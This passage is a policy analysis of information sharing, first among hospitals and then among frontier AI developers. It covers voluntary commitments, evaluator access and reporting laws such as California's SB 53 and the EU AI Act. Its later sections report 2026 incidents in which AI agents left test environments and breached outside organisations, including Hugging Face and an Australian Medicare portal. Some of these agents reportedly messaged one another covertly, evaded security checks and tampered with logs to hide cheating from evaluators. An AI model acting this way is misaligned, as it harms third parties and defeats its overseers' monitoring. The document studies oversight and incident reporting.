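Some legal barriers are real. Federal rules, for example, restrict sharing many addiction-treatment records without the patient's consent. In other cases people misread the law, as FBI agents did before 2001, or cite it because that is safer than giving their real reason. Karen DeSalvo, then head of ONC, said in 2016 that information blocking sometimes came from misunderstandings of HIPAA and sometimes from business practices such as paywalls, according to Health Data Management's *Industry leaders question prevalence of information blocking*.

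One way to tell these apart is to remove whatever the law protects and see whether the objection remains. Several people told Lips and colleagues that health practitioners cited the Privacy Act even when nobody was asking for a client's personal details. The act covers only personal information, so it could not have been the obstacle. Hussey's offer to keep research data private was a similar test, and most of the authors who had cited ethics still sent nothing.

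Researchers can also compare institutions under the same law. *Health information exchange policies of 11 diverse health systems* covered organisations that used the same company's exchange software but decided for themselves whether to search automatically for outside records and whether to require special consent from patients. Those decisions affected how many records they exchanged. An organisation may say the law requires it to get extra consent, but if others in the same state don't ask for it, the requirement is probably the organisation's own choice. Comparisons between states are weaker because their laws differ.

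Honest mistakes and excuses are harder to separate, because both lead people to cite a rule that does not apply. Explaining the law should help tell them apart, since someone who has misread it should then share, while someone using it as an excuse will probably find another objection. The Cures Act gives hospitals some reason to stay mistaken, because a provider breaks its ban on information blocking only if it knows its practice is unreasonable.

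ONC could test this by sending a randomly chosen half of hospitals a written assurance that a particular kind of exchange is lawful, then counting the records every hospital sends. If the hospitals with the assurance sent more than the others, legal doubt had been holding some of them back. If they sent no more, the law probably had not been stopping them, even if they had said in the survey that it was.

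## AI developers' sharing promises against the public record

American hospitals answer annual surveys about data sharing, and some of the networks that connect them count the records they carry. Frontier AI developers publish no comparable figures on what they share with one another or their governments, so outsiders have to judge how much they share from the wording of their promises, their announcements and the accounts of the few bodies that have received their data.

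### What the developers promised

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined the following year. One commitment was to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept this commitment.

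At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including nine that had signed the White House commitments, agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. If details were too sensitive to publish, the companies promised to share them "as appropriate" with trusted bodies, including their home governments.

Some of these frameworks contain sharing clauses. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, collected them for the 2025 edition of its index. It found that Google and Anthropic had promised to notify a government about dangerous models, but found no such promise from OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

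| Promise | Made by | Operative words | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies | "work toward information sharing" | Making no effort at all |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies | Share sensitive details "as appropriate" | Unclear, since the company judges what is appropriate |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, 2025 | Six companies | "enables signatories to share" | Unknown, since the text is not public |
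| Google's safety framework, 2025 | Google | "we aim to share relevant information" | Having no such aim |
| Anthropic's safety framework, 2025 | Anthropic | "We will notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" | Sending no notice about a model that needs more than Anthropic's second level of protection |

Under Google's clause, Google decides whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, whether the risk is both material and unmitigated, which authority is appropriate, and whether telling that authority would help. Even when these conditions are met, Google only aims to share information. Anthropic's clause was much firmer. Because Anthropic announces how much protection each model needs, outsiders could tell when a notice was due, but they couldn't tell whether the company had sent it unless Anthropic or the government said so.

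Frameworks are vague about much more than sharing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" even for major steps like pausing development. Part of the shortfall comes from applying the standards of old industries to a young one, since even a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored only 54%. But that is still three times the median, so most companies could have scored much higher by adopting practices their peers already used.

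Wording a commitment as an aim now has legal consequences. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but a statement of what the company aims to do seems hard to violate.

### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues turned the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies. Two people scored every answer separately. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 answers and settled the rest in discussion with the other authors. They accepted as evidence only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

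Four of the questions concerned sharing. To earn the point for sharing with other companies, a company had to pass on non-public information about safety risks, capabilities or attempts to defeat safeguards, and do so mainly for safety. Commercial partnerships did not count. Credit for sharing with government required a lasting arrangement, so an executive's testimony to Congress did not count. Meta claimed to have met the commitment by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations, but Wang and colleagues gave it no credit because that information was public.

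| Question | Companies credited | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does it share with other companies? | 9 of 16 (56%) | Often membership of the Frontier Model Forum |
| Does it share with government? | 2 of 16 (12.5%) | OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements with the US AI Safety Institute |
| Does it belong to a forum on safety standards? | 16 of 16 (100%) | Membership of a consortium run by the same institute |
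| Does its forum share sensitive information about risks? | 7 of 16 (44%) | Mostly membership of the Frontier Model Forum |

Some of these points were probably too generous. Amazon, for example, earned the first point because it belonged to the Forum, "which facilitates information-sharing among companies". But the evidence only ran to December 2024, and the Forum's members did not sign their sharing agreement until March 2025. Before then, the Forum had mainly tried out briefings on work that its members were publishing anyway.

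The six Forum members had the six highest overall scores, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Membership was worth at most two of the 30 points, so those points explain only a small part of the gap.

Other scores probably give too little credit. Wang and colleagues scored a company zero if they found no public evidence that it had kept a promise, and acknowledged that it might have done so without publishing proof. Google got a zero for sharing with government, but according to *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024), by June 2024 its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, had kept a promise to let a British government institute test its models.

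A score of zero on sharing with government can therefore mean that a company shared nothing, that it shared in confidence, or that nobody outside knows. Outsiders can establish that a company shared nothing only if the company admits it or a body that should have received the data says it didn't. A recipient can confirm confidential sharing by describing what it received without revealing the contents. For most of the 14 companies that scored zero, outsiders have neither kind of evidence. The scores are consistent with only 2 of the 16 companies sharing with governments, but also with all 16 doing so.

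### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed its information-sharing agreement after spending about a year working out the scope and legal protections with their lawyers and technical experts. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three categories of information the agreement covers. The first is vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer has forbidden. The second is threats, such as the methods people use to try to break into or manipulate a model. The third is "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to operate autonomously. A company's account of what its own AI agents did wrong during a test would fit these categories only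 loosely.

The agreement seems to permit sharing, and it makes exchange among the members safer and easier, but nothing the Forum has published suggests that a member must send any particular item. Information also stays among the six members, so a developer outside the group, such as xAI, could have the same flaw as a member and never hear of it. In February 2026 the Forum said it planned to try sharing with other frontier developers.

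The Forum has said less about what recipients may do with the information. Its stated purpose is to manage serious risks to national security and public safety, and it says its arrangements keep exchanges confidential and protect intellectual property. The only use it has described in any detail is its own, when it drew on the agreement to prepare guidance and test data on "dual-use" prompts, questions that could help either a legitimate researcher or an attacker.

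Antitrust law makes sharing harder, because competitors who exchange sensitive information may also be coordinating prices or products. The 2015 cyber act protects companies that exchange data on cyberattacks, but it probably would not cover a finding that a model can help someone design a pathogen. In June 2026 the Forum's director asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies can share under antitrust and export control law, and on when the public could obtain what they voluntarily give to government (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

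Evidence that members have used the agreement comes almost entirely from the Frontier Model Forum. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute called the details of its use "unclear". The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had "successfully shared" information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. The update does not give the number of items shared or the date of any exchange, and it describes no case in which a warning from one company led another to fix something. In his testimony four months later, Meserole referred Congress to the same update for details.

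Some sharing has very probably taken place, because staff at six companies would know if the Forum had invented it, and the jailbreak collections are a fairly specific example. It is much less certain that the sharing made models safer, since the Forum has an interest in reporting success and has published nothing that would let anyone check.

The Forum has good reason to keep the contents of shared reports secret, because attackers could use a working jailbreak until every affected developer has fixed it. But that doesn't fully explain the absence of totals. NASA keeps pilots' names confidential and still publishes monthly totals. The Forum's problem is harder, because with only six members, a monthly total might reveal who had reported what. An annual total would reveal less, but like the count of cyber indicators, it would be a poor measure of quality. A few anonymous cases in which a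 shared report led to a fix would be more useful.

### When rivals have a common competitor

More specific news of sharing came in April 2026, when the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to exchange information about "adversarial distillation". In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one. This can be legitimate, but the American companies accuse Chinese competitors of doing it on a large scale and against their terms of service. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

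The companies say they do this work for safety, because copied models often lack the original's safeguards. They also have a strong commercial reason. US officials have estimated that copying costs the companies billions of dollars a year in profit, according to an anonymous source.

The two-developer game shows why developers need little encouragement to share reports about copiers. In the original version, a developer lost 3 by reporting a flaw in its own safeguards. Suppose that a developer reporting a copier loses only 1, because the report exposes no fault of its own, and gains 2, because a copier that its rival also blocks will build a weaker product. The sender is then better off by 1 whatever the rival does, so it would share even without a promise. Cooperation against copying is therefore weak evidence that the same companies would report an embarrassing flaw.

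Even this sharing remained limited. People familiar with the effort said the companies were unsure what antitrust rules allowed them to exchange. The companies wanted government guidance, so they had reason to stress the problem. But they had little reason to withhold information that would help them all against a competitor, so legal uncertainty is a more believable explanation here than it would be if the information embarrassed the sender.

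### Flaws that outsiders report

Developers also receive reports of flaws from outside researchers, and one jailbreak can work on several companies' models. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts. They found that recipients do not by default pass reports on to other organisations. A researcher who wants to tell every affected developer must find the right channel at each company and fill in a different form each time. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Those from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI covered only the company's own systems.

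Eight of the 12 systems had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, so reports sometimes reach those organisations, but researchers can't count on it. Many researchers did not know that the developers' channels existed, and some posted jailbreaks on social media, where attackers can read them too.

Much of this looks more like the missing contact details that South Carolina hospitals complained about than like secrecy. With help from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, Longpre and colleagues built a form that can send one report to several developers and databases at once. The companies' help suggests that they don't object to receiving such reports, but it doesn't show that they would pass on flaws they had found themselves. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, said that no widely adopted framework existed for sharing AI failures in confidence,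 according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*.

### Testing by governments and rivals

The public record is clearer on evaluation results, because outside testers need access to a model and often publish what they find. In November 2023, several leading developers agreed to let the UK's new AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Haven reported that by June 2024 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had allowed this, but that it was uncertain whether OpenAI had. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that such testing was "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement".

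In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda that would give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models "prior to and following their public release", according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. These were more precise than the White House commitments because they specified the recipient, the models and the time of access. The British institute had already tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that summer and shared its results in confidence with the American one.

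Later that year, the two institutes published joint reports on their pre-release tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. The British institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, has continued to publish results, including an April 2026 study of how well OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could carry out cyberattacks. In May 2026 the US government reached agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to review their models before release. Published results show that a developer gave access, but they don't show what it withheld or how many other results remain confidential.

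In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings that August. No written commitment required this. The exercise is good evidence that direct rivals can exchange uncomfortable results, although both companies chose to take part and neither had to give the other access to an unreleased model.

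A larger trial followed in early 2026, with testing by METR, an outside nonprofit that studies what AI models can do and whether they behave as intended. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. Each company received a private report. METR said the companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the public report but had no editorial control over that report. It also said that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

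That statement makes confidential sharing much easier to trust, because readers learn from the recipient whether the missing material matters. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined part of an Anthropic risk report, similarly discloses what METR saw. Anthropic gave METR five passages that it had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The public therefore knows that someone outside Anthropic has read the removed passages. The Forum has offered no comparable statement from a recipient.

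### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents alarmed the public by attacking the company Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same, with "employee-like access". Later that month, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

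Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reported that Anthropic agreed in October to give six METR staff access similar to that of its own risk assessment team. Anthropic's employees may share almost anything with them except user data, legal matters and details of how the models are built. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers, Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

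| Arrangement | Who sees the results first | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|
| US and UK institutes, from 2023 | The institute and the developer | The institutes have published some results |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Both companies | Each company, about the other's models |
| METR's trial with four developers, early 2026 | METR and the company concerned | METR, after companies clear non-public evidence |
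| METR at Anthropic | METR and Anthropic | METR, with redactions only in categories set in advance |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Apollo and OpenAI | Apollo, with redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce and OpenAI | Transluce, except on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Mainly OpenAI's researchers | Goodfire, as the work progresses |

OpenAI's terms are much narrower than Altman's promise. METR will examine misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than the broad survey METR had proposed, an admission developers rarely make publicly.

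Outside assessors also have a harder time reaching OpenAI's staff and messages than an employee would. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Apollo's own announcement contains these conditions.

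OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for outside assessments, that it expects to deepen them, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Some limits on assessors' access are reasonable, because a team with free access to source code and unreleased models could accidentally leak them, and users did not agree to let outsiders read their conversations. But these concerns don't justify requiring an assessor to get approval before talking to a willing employee about safety.

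None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, which is where an ordinary auditor would start. The blogger thezvi points out this gap in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, while welcoming the projects as better than nothing.

Under its deal with OpenAI, Apollo Research can publish important information from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. That rule alone would let OpenAI block much of what its staff reveal, but Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo can do the same for redactions, and OpenAI may not request one simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the deal.

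These rights at least let Apollo tell outsiders that something is missing. If Apollo reports that OpenAI refused to confirm three statements, readers know the statements exist and can ask why OpenAI refused. The refusals could still have innocent reasons, such as an employee's mistake. Apollo must also be willing to report them, even though it may want to work with OpenAI again. Its team will be at OpenAI for four months, until about March 2027.

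Money raises a similar concern. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closer to that standard because it bars evaluators from holding shares in the company or taking funding from it, but few nonprofits can afford to work on those terms for long.

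Employees have the most to tell evaluators, but some may be afraid to. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to working with independent assessors. Outsiders can't settle which account is right. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak, as some FBI agents had been before 2001.

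## The AI incidents of 2026: who told whom, and when

In 2026, AI agents from at least four developers got into the computer systems of outside organisations without permission. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps with little supervision. Many of these agents were being tested at the time. The affected organisations needed to know so they could repair the damage, governments so they could judge the danger, and other developers so they could check their own tests. Some of this information was passed on within a day, but some took months.

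The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the San Francisco news site Mission Local, and *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis. "Unknown" means the date does not appear in the public accounts used here.

| Event | Developer aware | Affected party told | Authority told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
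| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, July 11–13 | July 20, with earlier signs from late May | July 20, though Hugging Face had already found the attack | European Commission, before July 21; US law enforcement, date unknown | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal, June 18 | August | September 10 | September 10 (the government was the affected party) | By late September |
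| OpenAI agents hijack a German website, May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Early September, by Reuters |
| OpenAI pre-release model leaves its test environment and posts to GitHub, date unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | July 20 |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations, from April | Unknown | Unknown | European Commission, before the public | July 30 |
| Meta systems enter outside organisations' systems, date unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By September 9 |
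| Google's Gemini hacks three companies during an outside lab's test, date unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Nearly two months later, when a newspaper asked |

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's staff had several chances to recognise the problem before its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. By May 26, agents in training had reached the internet against the rules and were leaving one another messages on an internal server, and an internal team noticed both. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, after the server failed, responders found that the agents had taken control of it. The responders shut it down, and the tests resumed on July 7.

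On July 6, OpenAI promptly told one outside company, JFrog, about the flaw that the agents had used in JFrog's server software. Software companies have a settled routine for reporting flaws in one another's products, but OpenAI seems to have had no equally settled routine for agents that misbehaved. The leaders in charge of incident response also did not yet understand that the agents were communicating or why it mattered.

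Hugging Face discovered the July attack on its own and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. On July 19 another alert went off inside OpenAI. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and on July 20 they asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, and that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. This exchange let the companies make the connection faster than either could have alone.

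OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly the day after its exchange with Hugging Face, which came 55 days after the first internal sighting. In its report, OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

### Australia, Anthropic, Meta and Google

The Australian case went much worse. An OpenAI agent reportedly entered the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on June 18. The government reportedly heard about it 84 days later, on September 10. OpenAI says it learned of the access only in August, which would account for most of the gap. According to Fischer and Presta, it then waited about a month and sent its warning to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have passed on its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its own investigation.

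Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing old tests. On July 30 it disclosed that three Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations because of misconfigured test environments that were meant to have no internet access (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the tests dated back to April. Some of the breaches may therefore have gone unreported for three months, though nobody outside Anthropic can say how much of that time the company knew about them.

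Mission Local reported that by early September Meta had also disclosed that its systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations. In Google's case, an outside laboratory was running the test in which Gemini hacked three companies. Google told the public only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. It may have told the three companies much earlier.

### Why California did not require a report

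California's SB 53 sets a 15-day limit for reporting a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold".

Snow's reported remark did not discuss the definition in detail, but two lawyers, Arnold and Llerena, had done so in July. Their paper, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), points out that three of the law's four categories require actual harm.

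| What happened to the model | What else the law requires | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gained access to its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or altered or stole them | Death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| It caused harm of the kind the law calls catastrophic | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Far below this |
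| Its developer lost control of it | Death or bodily injury | Arguably a loss of control, but no known injury |
| It deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring | The deception took place outside a test meant to provoke it, and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe | Disputed |

The dispute is therefore about the last category, which applies only if all its conditions hold. One is that the model used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer". In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had simply used every means they could find. The technical report that OpenAI published on August 26, sixteen days after Snow spoke, makes deception look more likely. In it, OpenAI reported that models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs so that the evaluator would not notice they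 had cheated. External investigations by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that the agents had evaded automated security checks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

The deception must also have happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* took this to exclude OpenAI's entire test. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading fits the words better, because OpenAI designed the test to measure how well its models could hack a practice target, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company.

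The hardest condition to meet is that the incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena note that models that can hack on their own could do more damage, but so could most models as they become more capable, and this incident injured nobody and cost little. But OpenAI itself calls the episode the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, and "a critical shift in the security landscape". A state official could reasonably have decided either way. In September, a spokesperson for Snow's office defended the narrow reading, saying that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

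Arnold and Llerena criticise the definition as somewhat circular. An official usually can't tell whether an incident reveals deception or a greater risk of catastrophe without the details that a report would supply. The developer has those details, so in practice it is the first to judge whether it must report.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Wiener was running for Congress on his record when he said this, and nobody can test the claim.

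Even under a wider definition, the reporting deadline would have depended on when the 15 days began. If they began on July 20, when OpenAI connected its agents with Hugging Face, the deadline would have been August 4, two weeks after OpenAI told the public. If they began with the June 27 alert, it would have been July 12, in the middle of the attack. If they began on May 26, it would have been June 10, a month before the attack started. The earliest report would have been the most useful, but it would have described an event that had not yet harmed anyone outside OpenAI, the kind of event SB 53 is least likely to require companies to report.

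### The duty in the European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". They must report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, "without undue delay". According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a reporting form and says that filing it is not an admission of wrongdoing. The duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until August 2, 2026, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Fines can now reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

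Commission officials told Reuters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission about their incidents before telling the public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on July 20 and announced it on July 21, so the Commission probably heard within a day.

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to send that notice. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare, concludes that the act did require it, but that future incidents might not have to be reported. Fischer and Presta consider the question open, and the Financial Express account describes the companies' briefings as voluntary.

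Part of the disagreement is about the word "serious". The act's definition covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property. Fischer and Presta argue that the attack on Hugging Face may fit none of these. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, which supports the case for reporting, but it is not binding.

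The other difficulty is that the act mainly covers models on the market. The Next Web notes that an internal research model, which OpenAI never released, carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI does not describe that model as internal-only. Its involvement probably makes the attack easier to bring under the act than one by a research model alone.

The Commission takes a broad view of its powers. One of its officials said it would not apply the rules to testing as such, but that the act applies once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the act, disagree and say the rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development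 phase", according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. Both sides have an interest in how the act is read, since the Commission wants to show that its law works and the members of parliament want further legislation on liability.

Even if the Commission is right, the duty to report depends on where the damage occurs. If an unreleased model escaped from a test and entered only an Australian government website, the EU market would be unaffected and the AI Office would apparently not be entitled to a report, even though the underlying fault could be the same as in a case that reached a European company.

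Early notice also gave the AI Office less information than it wanted. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the office judged the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered to be insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. The Next Web relayed this report in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), but the Commission has not officially named the recipients. The first such requests under the act went out on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, and a company can be fined for an incorrect or misleading answer. The office thus moved from relying on the companies' duty to report to using its own right of access, which it could do only because it already knew that something had happened. It has about 125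 staff to deal with the answers, which Benifei says is nowhere near enough.

### The rules at the end of 2026

The incidents produced many proposals but little new law on reporting. Fischer and Presta wrote on November 30 that no US federal law clearly required companies to report such breakouts, and that none of the breakouts so far had clearly met the states' definition.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On November 18 Newsom published proposals that include wider incident reporting, independent testing, and a state power to order the shutdown of a dangerous model (Random Lengths News, 2026, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*). He had also recently signed two laws, but their purpose is to set standards for the independent bodies that check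 AI systems, not to widen the duty to report.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. Both give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, but their definitions of such an incident are essentially the same as California's. An event like the Hugging Face breach would raise the same doubts about whether it met the definition. The shorter deadline would matter only for incidents that did, and the 2026 incidents caused trouble mostly because they did not clearly meet it.

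### Four ways that notification failed

The simplest reason a developer fails to report an incident is that it does not know about it. OpenAI did not realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended, and it apparently missed the intrusion in Australia for much longer. A deadline that runs from discovery does not require a report during this time. Anthropic could report its three breaches only because it went back and looked for them.

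At other times people saw what was happening but did not recognise it as serious. OpenAI's staff saw the agents reach the internet in May, traced the alert in June and found a compromised server in July, and each time they treated the event as an internal problem. This was partly excusable, because the staff on call in June had to decide whether to stop a test, whereas warning Hugging Face would have required them to guess what the agents would do next. Readers of the CIA's cables about the future hijackers were in a similar position, since each cable looked much less important before the attacks than after.

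The May sighting was a near miss. There was a similar one six weeks before the TWA crash in 1974, and only one airline's pilots heard about it. OpenAI also had about six weeks between the sighting and the attack on Hugging Face. Other developers were running similar tests, and some of Anthropic's breaches may have happened in those weeks. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement allowed OpenAI and Anthropic to exchange warnings, but it did not clearly cover a developer's account of what its own agents had done.

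In California, even a developer that recognised the danger would have had no clear duty to report it. SB 53 did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta or the German website either, according to Mission Local. This gap did little harm in July because OpenAI told Hugging Face, the Commission and the public anyway, but it would do much more if a developer preferred to keep quiet.

The Australian case is the clearest example of a developer that knew about an incident and told the affected party late. If OpenAI learned of the intrusion around August 10, a month before it told the government, the intrusion went undetected for about 53 days and OpenAI took about 31 more to report it. A duty to tell the affected government within 72 hours would have cut the total from 84 days to about 56, though better monitoring could have saved more time. OpenAI also sent its message to a general inbox,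 a poor channel because a message may count as sent without reaching anyone who can act on it. British health bodies have a similar problem finding the right contact in each hospital.

Google's delay in telling the public is harder to judge. A developer may have good reason to notify hacked companies quickly but wait before making an incident public. If other attackers could still use the weaknesses that Gemini found, early publicity would have put the three companies it hacked at greater risk. But Google made its announcement in answer to a journalist's question, so the timing does not appear to have been planned.

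### The case for the developers

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily disclosed much more to the public than California required them to report to the state. OpenAI published a long account of its own mistakes and let METR and Redwood Research investigate, and Anthropic published a detailed report on its breaches. Arnold and Llerena observe that a report under the state laws needs little more than a date and a brief summary.

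The outside investigation was narrow. OpenAI restricted it to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, which left out the sighting in May and the response after July 19. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and repaired the failure. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local that the report was good but barely touched on OpenAI's failures as an organisation. The public therefore still relies largely on OpenAI to learn what the company knew and when.

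OpenAI's candour is also weaker evidence than it appears, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI may well have disclosed its role anyway, but it had little hope of keeping it secret. Anthropic's disclosure is stronger evidence because the company went looking for incidents, which Laube and Böhme would expect a firm to avoid if it mainly feared punishment.

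One disclosure can also lead to others. Anthropic announced its findings nine days after OpenAI's statement, and Meta's disclosure followed within weeks. The timing suggests that OpenAI's statement prompted at least some of this, since developers who read about a rival's escaped agents have reason to check their own logs. No law required OpenAI to warn its competitors, but its public statement reached all of them at once, including those outside the Frontier Model Forum.

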